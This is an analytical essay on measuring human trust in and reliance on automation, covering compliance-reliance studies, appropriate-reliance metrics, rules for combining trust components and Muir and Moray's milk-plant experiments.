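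People also leave items unopened when they have no alarm. If an inspector leaves 90 per cent of unflagged items unopened, but would have left 90 per cent of the items unopened without an alarm, the silence hasn't changed her behaviour. The experimenter therefore needs a session without the alarm for comparison.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people did a flight task while a second system gave them signals. The system's rate of false alarms affected their compliance (how they responded to alarms) but not their reliance (how they responded to silence). A researcher who records only responses to alarms therefore can't assume that responses to silence would have changed too. How a model combines its components determines whether such results call for one kind of trust or two.

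### When reliance is the measure of trust

Suppose a researcher tests Lee and See's claim that trust increases reliance, and she measures both trust and reliance by the share of advice that people follow. The two measures will match perfectly whatever anyone thinks of the aid, so the test cannot disprove the claim.

Lee and See avoid this circular reasoning by defining trust as an attitude, which people may or may not act on. Experimenters can easily reintroduce the circular reasoning. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many studies have treated trust and reliance as interchangeable, and that some call reliance a "behavioral trust measure".

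Circular reasoning is harder to spot when the two measures have different names. A researcher might count takeovers to measure trust and record the time spent in automated mode to measure reliance. But a driver who keeps taking over necessarily spends less time in automated mode, so part of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined.

Researchers can also assume that reliance shows trust when they explain a result afterwards. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship past another with an aid that recommended which way to turn. In their second experiment, the aid was always right on easy problems, but wrong on 27 per cent of moderate problems and 41 per cent of difficult ones. The students followed its advice on 81 per cent of easy problems, 73 per cent of moderate ones and 64 per cent of difficult ones.

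Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the aid more when problems were harder, but students complied with it less. They attribute this to a loss of trust, as students learned from feedback that the aid erred more on hard problems. Because they asked about trust only once, at the end of the session, they had no separate rating for hard problems. They infer that trust fell on those problems from the same drop in compliance that the loss of trust is meant to explain. They also suggest that students were overconfident about difficult problems, which would account for the drop without any change in trust.

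Researchers can still use behaviour to measure trust when they aren't testing whether trust affects reliance. If everything else that affects takeovers stays the same, a researcher could use takeovers to test whether people trust a car less after it makes an error, but she couldn't use the same takeovers to show that trust affects reliance. For the same reason, models that use an equation to infer trust from interventions need separate evidence of trust.

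### Other reasons to rely

According to Schoeffer and colleagues, trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds task difficulty and previous experience with the automation to these factors. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter has to keep such factors the same for all participants.

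| Other cause | How it can produce reliance without trust | How a design can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | An operator leaves the controller on because she has three other pumps to watch. | Give everyone the same additional tasks, and few enough to leave time for manual control. |
| Low self-confidence | A novice doubts the aid but doubts herself more. | Train people to the same standard, measure their confidence before they see the aid, and compare people with similar confidence. |
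| Orders | A nurse follows a program because her hospital requires it. | Tell people that they may accept or reject the advice, and pay them for correct answers wherever the answers come from. |
| No alternative | A driver follows her navigation system because she has no map. | Offer a manual method that works and takes about the same effort. |
| Difficult task | An inspector accepts advice on items that she can't judge herself. | Use the same items in every condition. |

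Without such controls, the researcher can mistake another cause for trust. Pharmer and colleagues note that high workload may increase compliance without affecting trust. If compliance were the only measure, busy people would appear more trusting.

The level at which the experimenter fixes each cause also matters. If she gives all her operators so much to do that nobody can run the pump by hand, workload is constant, but so is reliance, and trust cannot affect it. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust mediates an effect on behaviour only if the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the system involves some risk. A study that meets neither condition and finds no link between trust and reliance does not contradict Lee and See.

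Tight control also makes the link between trust and reliance look stronger than it would in a working dairy, where workload and orders vary from shift to shift. When other influences are held constant, trust can account for much of the remaining variation in reliance.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an automated aid when it is right and not when it is wrong. How much people rely on an aid doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

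Suppose two operators each disagree with an aid on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the aid is right on 80 of them. Both can change their answers after seeing the advice.

| | Switches when the aid is right (of 80) | Switches when the aid is wrong (of 20) | Switch fraction | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Operator B | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |

Both operators switch 80 per cent of the time, so they rely on the aid equally as measured by the switch fraction. But operator A switches just as often when the aid is wrong as when it is right. She would have done better by always switching, which would have given her 80 correct answers. Operator B nearly always switches when the aid is right and seldom does when it is wrong. She makes eight mistakes, but she and the aid together do better than the aid alone.

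Two measures show the difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of disagreements with a correct aid in which the person switches to the aid's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong aid in which the person keeps their own answer. Operator A scores 80 per cent on AI reliance and 20 per cent on self-reliance, and operator B scores 95 and 80 per cent.

The same problem arises when people see the advice from the start. In an example by Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right about seven of ten decisions and a person follows its advice on seven. All ten of her decisions are right if she overrides the AI's three mistakes, but only four are right if she follows those mistakes and overrides three correct recommendations.

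Well-calibrated trust in the aid as a whole would not make operator A rely on it as operator B does. An operator who knows only that the aid is right in 80 per cent of disagreements should switch to its answer every time. To do better, she needs to know which recommendations to doubt, and that may come more from her knowledge of the task than from her attitude to the aid. Two operators could therefore give identical trust ratings and still differ in their reliance as much as A and B do. Anyone proposing a model in which calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance has to specify whether they mean trust in the system or in each piece of advice.

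### Three views of the same decisions

Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found three competing views. Ten experiments use the traditional view, judging reliance only by whether people's final answers follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 along with the two relative measures above. This view covers only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. The other two experiments use the dominance view, judging whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful.

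The review classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. These are the six that matter most for yes-or-no questions, since people rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
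| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

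Some of the disagreement is only about words. Replacing one's own wrong answer with the AI's correct one counts as "appropriate reliance" under one definition and as a beneficial form of "over-reliance" under another. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies has to check which definition each study used.

The last row of the table shows a substantive disagreement. Suppose operator B also had 100 questions on which she and the aid agreed from the start, and both were wrong about ten of them. Under the traditional view, those ten count as reliance on wrong advice, so she followed wrong advice in 14 of 30 cases, or 47 per cent. If only initial disagreements count, she followed it in 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. The formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements, which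 gives 4 per cent.

Raees and Papangelis want the field to settle on standard measures. A single standard would make studies easier to compare, but the best measure depends on what a researcher wants to know. A hospital that needs to know how many of an AI's errors get past its doctors should count the mistakes that the doctors and the AI share. A researcher testing whether trust makes people accept advice should leave those out, because people would have made the same mistakes without the advice. If experimenters published how many decisions fell into each row, readers could calculate whichever measure they needed.

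The review also shows that researchers often don't measure whether reliance is appropriate. Eight of the 22 studies report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right. All but two studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, who may be poor at spotting an AI's errors in unfamiliar tasks. Nearly all the measures apply only when advice is either right or wrong and people either accept or reject it. They have no category for a doctor who keeps two paragraphs of an AI's draft report and rewrites the third.

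### How closely trust and reliance go together

If trust guides reliance, people who trust automation more should tend to rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, describe the same result as no significant correlation.

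Pharmer and colleagues found stronger links in their own ship experiments. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 among the 72 students in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 20, 35 and 45 per cent. They call these correlations relatively low, since most of the variation in compliance is unrelated to rated trust. The correlations may even be slightly inflated, because the students rated their trust after the session, in a questionnaire that also asked whether they had followed the advice, and some may have judged their trust by what they remembered doing.

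Imprecise measurement, by contrast, makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' consistencies. If the true correlation is 0.6, and the consistencies are 0.7 for the trust rating and 0.6 for the behaviour, a researcher should expect to observe only 0.39. Noise can thus make a moderate link look weak, but only severe noise could hide one almost completely.

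Trust and reliance can also be strongly linked within each person even when their correlation across people is low. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 6 and follows 70 per cent of an aid's advice, while another rates his at 4 and follows 80 per cent. After the aid improves, both ratings rise by one point and both operators' reliance rises by ten percentage points. Each operator's trust and reliance rose together, yet the more trusting operator still relies on the aid less. Lee and See's loop describes how one person's trust and reliance change, so comparing people tests it only indirectly.

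Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. This is consistent with Lee and See's chain, in which reliability affects trust and trust is only one of several influences on reliance, so reliability should affect reliance less than it affects trust. The experiment by Holland and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the chain, because behaviour followed reliability while trust stayed flat. Unless the slider missed a change in trust or the mix of disagreements produced the trend, reliability must have affected behaviour through something other than trust.

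### Risk and failures in a driving simulator

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust and two kinds of reliance during the same drives. Forty people drove on a simulated motorway in a car that could steer itself, and they could watch YouTube videos while it did. Eight times per drive, they rated their trust from 1 to 7. The experimenters also counted how often drivers took over and tracked where they looked.

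The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures moved in the direction Lee and See's loop suggests. Earlier studies were less consistent, and some found no correlation between trust and monitoring. But Ebinger and colleagues' result does not show that lower trust caused the takeovers. A driver might grab the wheel because the car is drifting towards the next lane, whatever she thinks of the system in general, and rate her trust lower for the same reason.

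The swerves also make it hard to tell what lowered trust. Rain and money at stake are risks, but a swerve is also evidence of poor performance. The fall in trust would count against Lee and See's diagram, in which risk does not affect trust directly, only if it had come from the rain and the money. A drive with the same rain and stakes but no swerves would have separated the two. (Everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice usually raises trust, so the order should have worked against their result.)

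The third drive included two failures, in which the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Among the 20 drivers who encountered them early, trust fell after the first failure and was already rising ten seconds after the second ended. This is odd if trust follows recent performance, but drivers may have learned that the swerves ended safely. Trust then kept rising for some time, while monitoring rose after the failure and soon returned to its earlier level. A researcher who measured only monitoring would have concluded that the drivers' trust recovered sooner than their ratings suggest. Ebinger and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether trust and monitoring really recover differently. They measured monitoring over whole minutes and trust at particular moments, which could itself make the two appear to recover differently.

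The other 20 drivers experienced the failures late in the drive. Their trust fell by 35 per cent on average, compared with 31 per cent for the early group, but the difference was not significant. Like other claims about how much trust changed, these percentages depend on how the scale is numbered.

### Flawed reasoning and agreement

Agreement with a system can be mistaken for reliance on it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a single moral situation, described in a picture and text, along with an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People reported whether they saw an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar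 judgements.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, far higher than the correlations in the ship experiments. Park and colleagues treat agreement as a behavioural measure, but people rated it on the same seven-point scale as trust, just before they rated trust. People also did not give their own verdict before they saw the model's. Someone who already thought the behaviour was wrong would agree with a model that condemned it, however bad the model's reasoning. The correlation may therefore show only that people trust a model that shares their opinions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people would rely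 on the model in decisions with consequences.

They conclude that people often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. "Regardless" is too strong, because average trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. People who noticed an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust at 1.99 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. But the experimenters did not control who noticed, so people who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for errors.

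Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 per cent of people reported an error, compared with 47 per cent for the neutral wording. Average trust was 2.70 in both groups. If the experimenters had used failure to report errors as their measure of trust, they would have concluded that a confident tone makes people more trusting.

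## Combining the factors into one measure of trust

To find out whether trust increases reliance, a researcher has to know which people trust a machine more. This is hard when trust has several parts. One driver finds her navigation system accurate and easy to understand, but suspects it sends her past shops that pay its maker. Another finds it less accurate but has no suspicions about it. Conceptual models of trust don't settle which driver trusts the system more.

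The researcher can record one person's opinions of one system at one time as a trust vector, a list with one value for each component of trust. If Lee and See's components are scored from 0 to 1, the first driver's vector might be 0.9 for performance, 0.9 for process and 0.2 for purpose. The researcher needs a formula, called a combination rule, to turn the vector into a single level of trust or a prediction of what the driver will do.

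### Ranking vectors without a rule

Some vectors can be compared without a rule for combining their components. If a driver's vector was 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 last month and is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 now, her trust has risen, because two components went up and none went down. This assumes only that an increase in a component never lowers trust. If performance had gone up and purpose down, her trust could have risen or fallen, depending on how much each component counts. Without a rule, one vector ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one.

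Suppose a researcher ranks one person's trust above another's only when the first person scores higher on every component. If three components varied independently, she could rank only one pair of people in four. Components of trust tend to rise and fall together, which lets her rank more pairs. If scores were normally distributed and every two components had a correlation of 0.6, she could rank a little over half the pairs.

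A researcher could test a model using only pairs of drivers in which one scores higher than the other on every factor. If the higher-scoring drivers relied on the system no more than the lower-scoring ones, the combination rule could not be the reason. Drivers might still use the rating scale differently, so that one driver's 0.7 means the same as another's 0.6. Having each driver rate two systems avoids this problem, because each driver's ratings are then compared only with each other.

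### Muir's equations

Muir defined trust as a combination of the three expectations she took from Barber. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write her definition as a sum:

*T* = *P* + *C* + *F*

*T* is one person's trust in one machine, and *P*, *C* and *F* are that person's expectations of persistence, competence and fiduciary responsibility. The sum relies on the strong assumptions that all three expectations count equally and that each has the same effect whatever the levels of the other two. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that multiplying the expectations may be more accurate and that their weights may depend on the context.

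Muir also proposed a hypothetical regression equation that drops both claims:

*T* = *B*₀ + *B*₁*P* + *B*₂*C* + *B*₃*F* + *B*₄*PC* + *B*₅*PF* + *B*₆*CF* + *B*₇*PCF*

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *B*₀ | Trust when all three expectations are zero |
| *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃ | The rise in trust for each extra unit of persistence, competence or responsibility, when the other two are zero |
| *B*₄, *B*₅, *B*₆ | How much each unit of one expectation strengthens the effect of another, when the third is zero |
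| *B*₇ | How much each unit of the third expectation changes the interaction between the other two |

*B*₂ is the effect of competence on trust when the other factors are zero, so it does not measure the importance of competence in general. Suppose *B*₂ is 0.2, *B*₆ is 0.6, and the other interactions are zero. For a driver who expects no responsibility from her navigation system, raising competence by half a point raises trust by 0.1. For one who expects full responsibility (a score of 1), the same improvement raises trust by 0.4. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody can score zero, so *B*₂ would describe a person who cannot exist. Researchers usually solve this by subtracting the average from each rating, so that the coefficient describes someone with average expectations.

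A negative *B*₆ would mean that competence and responsibility can partly replace each other. A driver who is sure that the makers care about her interests might then give less weight to the system's competence.

Adding and multiplying are both special cases of the regression. Setting *B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃ to 1 and the rest to zero gives the sum, while setting only *B*₇ to 1 gives the product. An experimenter could therefore estimate the coefficients and see which rule they are closer to. But the equation is so flexible that some experiments cannot contradict it. If she sets each expectation at two levels, low and high, she gets eight combinations and eight average levels of trust. The equation has eight coefficients, so it fits any eight averages perfectly. To test the equation, she has to fix some of the coefficients or their signs in advance, or use more than two levels.

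Muir and Moray used sums in their own work, first of predictability, dependability and faith, and later of these three with competence, responsibility and reliability. The longer sum seems to treat its six components equally, but some of them overlap. A pump that holds its flow will probably seem more predictable, more competent and more reliable, so the sum counts its good performance three times and its responsibility once. Choosing which components to include is therefore also a way of weighting them. (The operators' own weights were probably unequal too, since *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that their trust rested mainly on perceived competence.)

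### Three rules, two navigation systems

The driver who is suspicious of her navigation system, X, also tries another, Y. She finds Y mediocre in every respect and gives it 0.6 each for performance, process and purpose.

| Rule | System X (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | System Y (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | X |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.22 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | Y |

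The rules disagree about whether good performance can make up for a doubtful purpose. Under the average it can, point for point. A weighted average would also favour X, unless purpose counted for more than about 43 per cent of the total. Under the minimum, nothing makes up for the weakest component. The product falls in between, because a low score on one component shrinks the contribution of the others without cancelling it. (Products of fractions are small, but taking the cube root puts them back on the original range, at 0.55 for X and 0.60 for Y.)

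They also make different predictions about what would raise trust in X. If its makers improved its performance score from 0.9 to 1, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 and the product from 0.16 to 0.18, but the minimum would stay at 0.20. If they instead convinced the driver that they were a little less interested in selling her route, raising the purpose score from 0.2 to 0.3, the average would again reach 0.70, but the product would rise to 0.24 and exceed Y's.

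The minimum is the easiest of these rules to contradict because it implies that better performance has no effect on trust as long as purpose is the weakest component.

The product has its own weakness, which is that the system with the higher score can depend on where the scale starts. The driver could have given the same opinions on a scale from 1 to 3, where 0.9 becomes 2.8, 0.2 becomes 1.4 and 0.6 becomes 2.2. X's product would then be 10.98 and Y's 10.65, so X would score higher. Multiplication makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the component, and nobody has shown that a trust rating has such a zero. Moving the start of the scale doesn't affect which system has the higher average or minimum, as long as all the components share the scale.

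None of the three rules accounts for how sure the driver is of each score, either. Muir treated confidence in an estimate as separate from trust. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, give the example of a user who thinks a machine is accurate 80 per cent of the time but is only 30 per cent sure of this. They do not settle how to combine the two beliefs, but suggest two mathematical theories of uncertain evidence that might do it.

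The amount of evidence behind a rating matters when new evidence arrives. Someone who has seen a system succeed 8 times in 10 and someone who has seen it succeed 800 times in 1,000 might both rate its performance at 0.8. After one more failure, the success rate falls to 73 per cent for the first person but stays at about 80 per cent for the second. A trust vector with a single number for performance doesn't distinguish between them before that failure.

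### What the order of the ratings can test

Choosing between adding and multiplying is harder if trust ratings are only ordinal, because a researcher could replace the driver's scores with any numbers in the same order, including their logarithms. For example, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 could be replaced with their natural logarithms, which are about −1.61, −0.51 and −0.11.

Adding these new scores gives about −1.8 for system X and −1.5 for system Y, so Y now ranks higher. Multiplying the old scores also ranked Y higher, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Any pattern of trust that fits a rule multiplying positive scores therefore also fits a rule adding their logarithms. If the researcher knows only the order of the scores, she has no reason to prefer one set of numbers over another, so she cannot tell from such data, however much she collects, whether people add or multiply.

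Zero is an exception because it has no logarithm. If one component can fall so low that the others stop mattering, multiplying the components can describe this, unlike adding them. An experimenter could test for this by telling people that a navigation system works for a criminal gang, then checking whether they still trust an accurate version more than an inaccurate one.

Ordinal ratings can also show that people neither add nor multiply the components of trust. Under both rules, the order in which a driver ranks systems that differ on one component should stay the same at every level of the others. For example, if she trusts a more accurate system more than a less accurate one when she knows how they work, she should also do so when she doesn't.

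In practice, more of a component could lower trust. A shopping assistant that serves its buyers earns more trust as it gets better at persuading them. But if buyers learn that sellers pay it to push expensive products, they may trust a persuasive assistant less than a clumsy one because it seems more dangerous. Adding positive scores, multiplying them or taking the lowest could not explain this reversal. Muir's regression could, with a negative coefficient for competence and a large positive one for its interaction with responsibility. The reversal would also undermine rankings made without a combining rule, since they assume that more of a component never lowers trust.

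A stricter test needs two components with three levels each. An experimenter could vary a navigation system's accuracy (low, medium or high) and how much it explains its routes (not at all, briefly or fully). A driver might trust low accuracy with brief explanations more than medium accuracy with none, so the first step up in explanation adds more to her trust than the first step up in accuracy. She might also trust medium accuracy with full explanations more than high accuracy with brief ones, so the second step up in explanation adds more too. If her trust is the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for explanation, both steps in explanation together must add more than both steps in accuracy. She should therefore trust low accuracy with full explanations more than high accuracy with none. If she trusts that combination less, no scores can make an additive model fit. Because logarithms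 turn multiplication into addition, no positive scores can make a multiplicative model fit either.

The experimenter should look for these patterns in each driver's ratings separately, because ratings averaged over drivers with different priorities can violate a rule that each driver's own ratings follow.

### How many components

A rule for combining the components of trust needs a list of them, and researchers disagree about how many to include. Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and found 62 different questionnaires about trust in machines. About half treated trust as a single factor, and the rest divided it into several.

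Razin and Feigh sorted the factors from the better-tested questionnaires into ten groups. Only three are components of trust: capability, affective trust (the belief that the machine supports the user's goals) and structural trust (the belief that it will keep to norms and laws). Another five, such as familiarity and a general faith in technology, are things they think lead to trust. The last two are the intention to use the machine and general trust, which questionnaires measure by asking about trust directly.

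Razin and Feigh also combined results from 15 studies that had estimated how strongly the factors were linked. The partial correlation with general trust, which allows for the other factors in each study, was 0.47 for capability, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust. These values are close enough that an equally weighted sum looks reasonable. But the estimates for capability and affective trust varied considerably between studies, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.26 to 0.67 and 0.17 to 0.57 respectively, so the right weights may differ from one machine to another. None of the links they report is an interaction, so their synthesis can't show whether people multiply the factors rather than add them.

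Many of the links also have little evidence behind them. Of the 29 examined, 15 rest on a single study. For three links, one study had the influence running in the opposite direction. One of these reversals, from general trust to capability, matters for any rule that combines the factors. If people rate a machine's capability higher because they already trust it, the correlation between the two doesn't show how much capability contributes to trust.

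Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, tried to measure Lee and See's three components directly. They wrote 21 statements, seven each for performance, process and purpose, and asked 326 people in China to rate highly automated cars that none of them had used. The answers formed two groups instead of three, with performance and process merged. The first group accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers and the second for only 6 per cent. A second sample gave similar results for another kind of automated car, which few people in it had used. When the same people rated phone navigation, which nearly all of them had used, their answers formed three groups.

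Cui and colleagues conclude that trust has two components before use and three afterwards. This is plausible, because someone who has never used a machine has little basis for separating what it does from how it works. But people rated different products before and after use, so the products may account for some of the change. The three groups of statements also match Lee and See's components only loosely. The purpose group included a statement about understanding the system, and the process group included one about the designers' intended use. If the number of components changes with use, a researcher can't simply compare a person's average score before and after, because the two averages measure different mixtures of components.

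Researchers find more components of trust when they ask about more things. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 72 statements from earlier questionnaires and interviews. They gave these to 1,546 people in China and the United States and kept 22, in four groups: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The same four groups fitted the answers of another 1,426 people. Affective trust includes the statement "AI is my close friend", which would not make sense in a questionnaire about a feed pump.

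The correlations between the four factors ranged in size from 0.27 to 0.66. Sun and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is not a single continuum. But they removed statements that belonged to more than one group, which makes the factors look more separate than they may be. All five statements about perceived risk are negative, and four of them come from the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, so this factor may again reflect wording.

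Sun and colleagues also sorted the second sample into six types of user, which gives better evidence. More than half (53.7 per cent) were high on all three kinds of trust and low on risk, 24.7 per cent were moderate on everything, and 4.6 per cent were low on trust and high on risk. A single score describes these three types, about 83 per cent of the sample, fairly well.

The other three types don't fit on a single scale from low to high trust. The smallest, at 3.7 per cent, combined high trust with high perceived risk, but people who agree with every statement would produce the same pattern. Another 7.4 per cent gave AI middling scores for competence but low ones for affective trust and benevolence. The remaining 6 per cent considered AI competent and low in risk but felt no emotional attachment to it. Agreeing with every statement can't explain this last pattern, because the statements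 about competence and attachment are all worded positively. A single score would therefore misrepresent a minority of users, and which users those are may matter a great deal to researchers who study companion chatbots or office software.

### One kind of trust or two

Behaviour, like questionnaires, can provide evidence on how many components trust has. If a single level of trust determines both compliance with alarms and reliance on silences, then anything that raises one by raising trust should also raise the other. State-trace analysis tests this by plotting one behaviour against the other, with a point for each experimental condition. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that all the points fall on one line if there is a single underlying process, and that some will very likely fall off it if there are several.

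If one level of trust determines both compliance and reliance, a line plotting one against the other should rise, though it may curve. But people might act on 75 per cent of one aid's alarms and rely on 90 per cent of its silences, while acting on 90 per cent of another aid's alarms and relying on 75 per cent of its silences. Judged by compliance, they trust the first aid less; judged by reliance, they trust it more. This contradiction depends only on which figures are higher, so changing the scale used for trust would not remove it. In a real experiment, the researcher also has to show that the reversal is larger than chance would produce.

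The experimenter also needs to test some aids whose errors are mostly false alarms and others whose errors are mostly misses. If she varies only an aid's overall accuracy, false alarms and misses become rarer or more common together, and both behaviours may change together even if people have two kinds of trust.

Rice used state-trace analysis to study dependence on automation in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009). Rice and Hunt (2009) describe an experiment of this kind in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*. People searched images for an enemy target after an aid gave a recommendation. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the type of error it made, then compared people's behavior with four theoretical models. Only a model with more than one process explained the results, and Rice and Hunt call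 the evidence conclusive.

That is strong evidence against a model in which one number determines both behaviours, but weaker evidence that people have two kinds of trust. By Meyer's analysis, a sensible user should respond to alarms according to how often alarms are right, and to silences according to how often silences are right. These two predictive values can move in opposite directions, so a user who only tracked them would also produce points off the line. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that researchers define compliance and reliance by behaviour alone, without implying that trust causes them. Frequent false alarms also interrupt people, which could change their responses without changing their trust.

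Measuring trust in the same experiment helps with this problem. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* had people rate the performance, process and purpose of a signalling system that was 90 or 60 per cent reliable and tended towards either false alarms or misses. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. Trust ratings accounted for at least part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence suggested that they did not help explain the link between misses and reliance. The ratings may not have captured how people feel about a silent alarm, or relying on silence may have little to do with trust. In either case, a researcher who used the ratings to predict both behaviours would be wrong about reliance.

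Compliance and reliance need not be fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Their 2007 results suggest that they do, because false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. A rule for predicting reliance on silences may therefore need to include people's experience of alarms, even if a rule for predicting compliance can leave out their experience of silences.

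### A single score or separate scores

The best argument for a single score is that people often have to make a single decision. A driver either follows a detour or doesn't, so she has to combine her opinions of the navigation system. Razin and Feigh found that general trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with people's intention to use a machine, compared with 0.33 for capability. Also, if researchers ask people directly how much they trust a system, they don't need to know how people combine their opinions.

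A single score is also practical. Razin and Feigh recommend a short questionnaire with at least three statements for researchers who must repeatedly interrupt a task and don't need to know why trust changes. When components are as closely related as performance and process were in Cui and colleagues' first sample, separate scores would add little information. Even Sun and colleagues, who reject a single continuum, report correlations for overall trust in AI, such as a correlation of 0.44 with how often people use AI.

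But a single score can hide the effect a researcher is looking for. If a company publishes how its navigation system chooses routes, drivers may understand the system better but discover that shops pay for some of the detours. If the process score rose by 0.2 and the purpose score fell by 0.2, the average would stay the same. The researcher would miss both effects and conclude that openness didn't change trust. To study how a design affects trust, Razin and Feigh recommend multi-factor questionnaires before and after the task.

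A researcher also needs separate scores to test a claim about one component, such as Lee and See's claim that people's beliefs about a machine's purpose affect their trust. But three components and two kinds of behaviour give her six correlations to choose from, so she should name the component and the behaviour before collecting data.

If she needs a single level of trust, she should also choose the combination rule in advance and check whether her conclusion holds under the others. Publishing the separate scores lets readers run the same check. They can calculate the average, the product or the minimum from the driver's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, but they can't recover the 0.2 from the average of 0.67 alone.

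## Testing the model's predictions in an experiment

Muir's model predicts that an operator's trust in a machine rests first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith. (The abstract of Jieun Lee's thesis reverses this order, probably by mistake, since the thesis's main text and *Revisiting Trust in Machines* both give the order above.) Muir and Moray tested this prediction in two experiments, published in 1996, in which students ran a simulated milk plant.

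### Running the milk plant

The students had to pasteurise as much milk as possible. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorted the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised. Hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk flowed back to the vat. Students controlled the heater by hand, but they could either type in flow rates for the pump or leave the pump to an automatic controller.

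According to Lee, the first experiment used graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, and the second used engineering graduates. The groups were small. In a comparison with the original, Lee lists six operators, all men, who trained for seven sessions and had to score at least 80 per cent before the experiment began.

The experimenters then introduced faults into the pump and its display. The pump could deliver the flow that the operator asked for, exceed it by a constant proportion, or vary at random. The display could be accurate or wrong in either of the same two ways. The three kinds of control and three kinds of display made nine versions of the plant.

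Operators rated the pump by marking lines 100 millimetres long. They rated its predictability (how well they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), its dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job), their faith in it (how well it would cope with conditions it might meet in future), and their overall trust in it.

Muir and Moray used regression to find which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at each stage of the operators' experience. If the model was right, predictability should have done best at the start and faith at the end. Instead, faith did best at the start, dependability in the middle, and predictability at the end.

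The experiment supported other predictions. Muir and Moray had expected trust to depend more on a machine's competence than on its responsibility, and it did. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on how the plant performed. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less closely.

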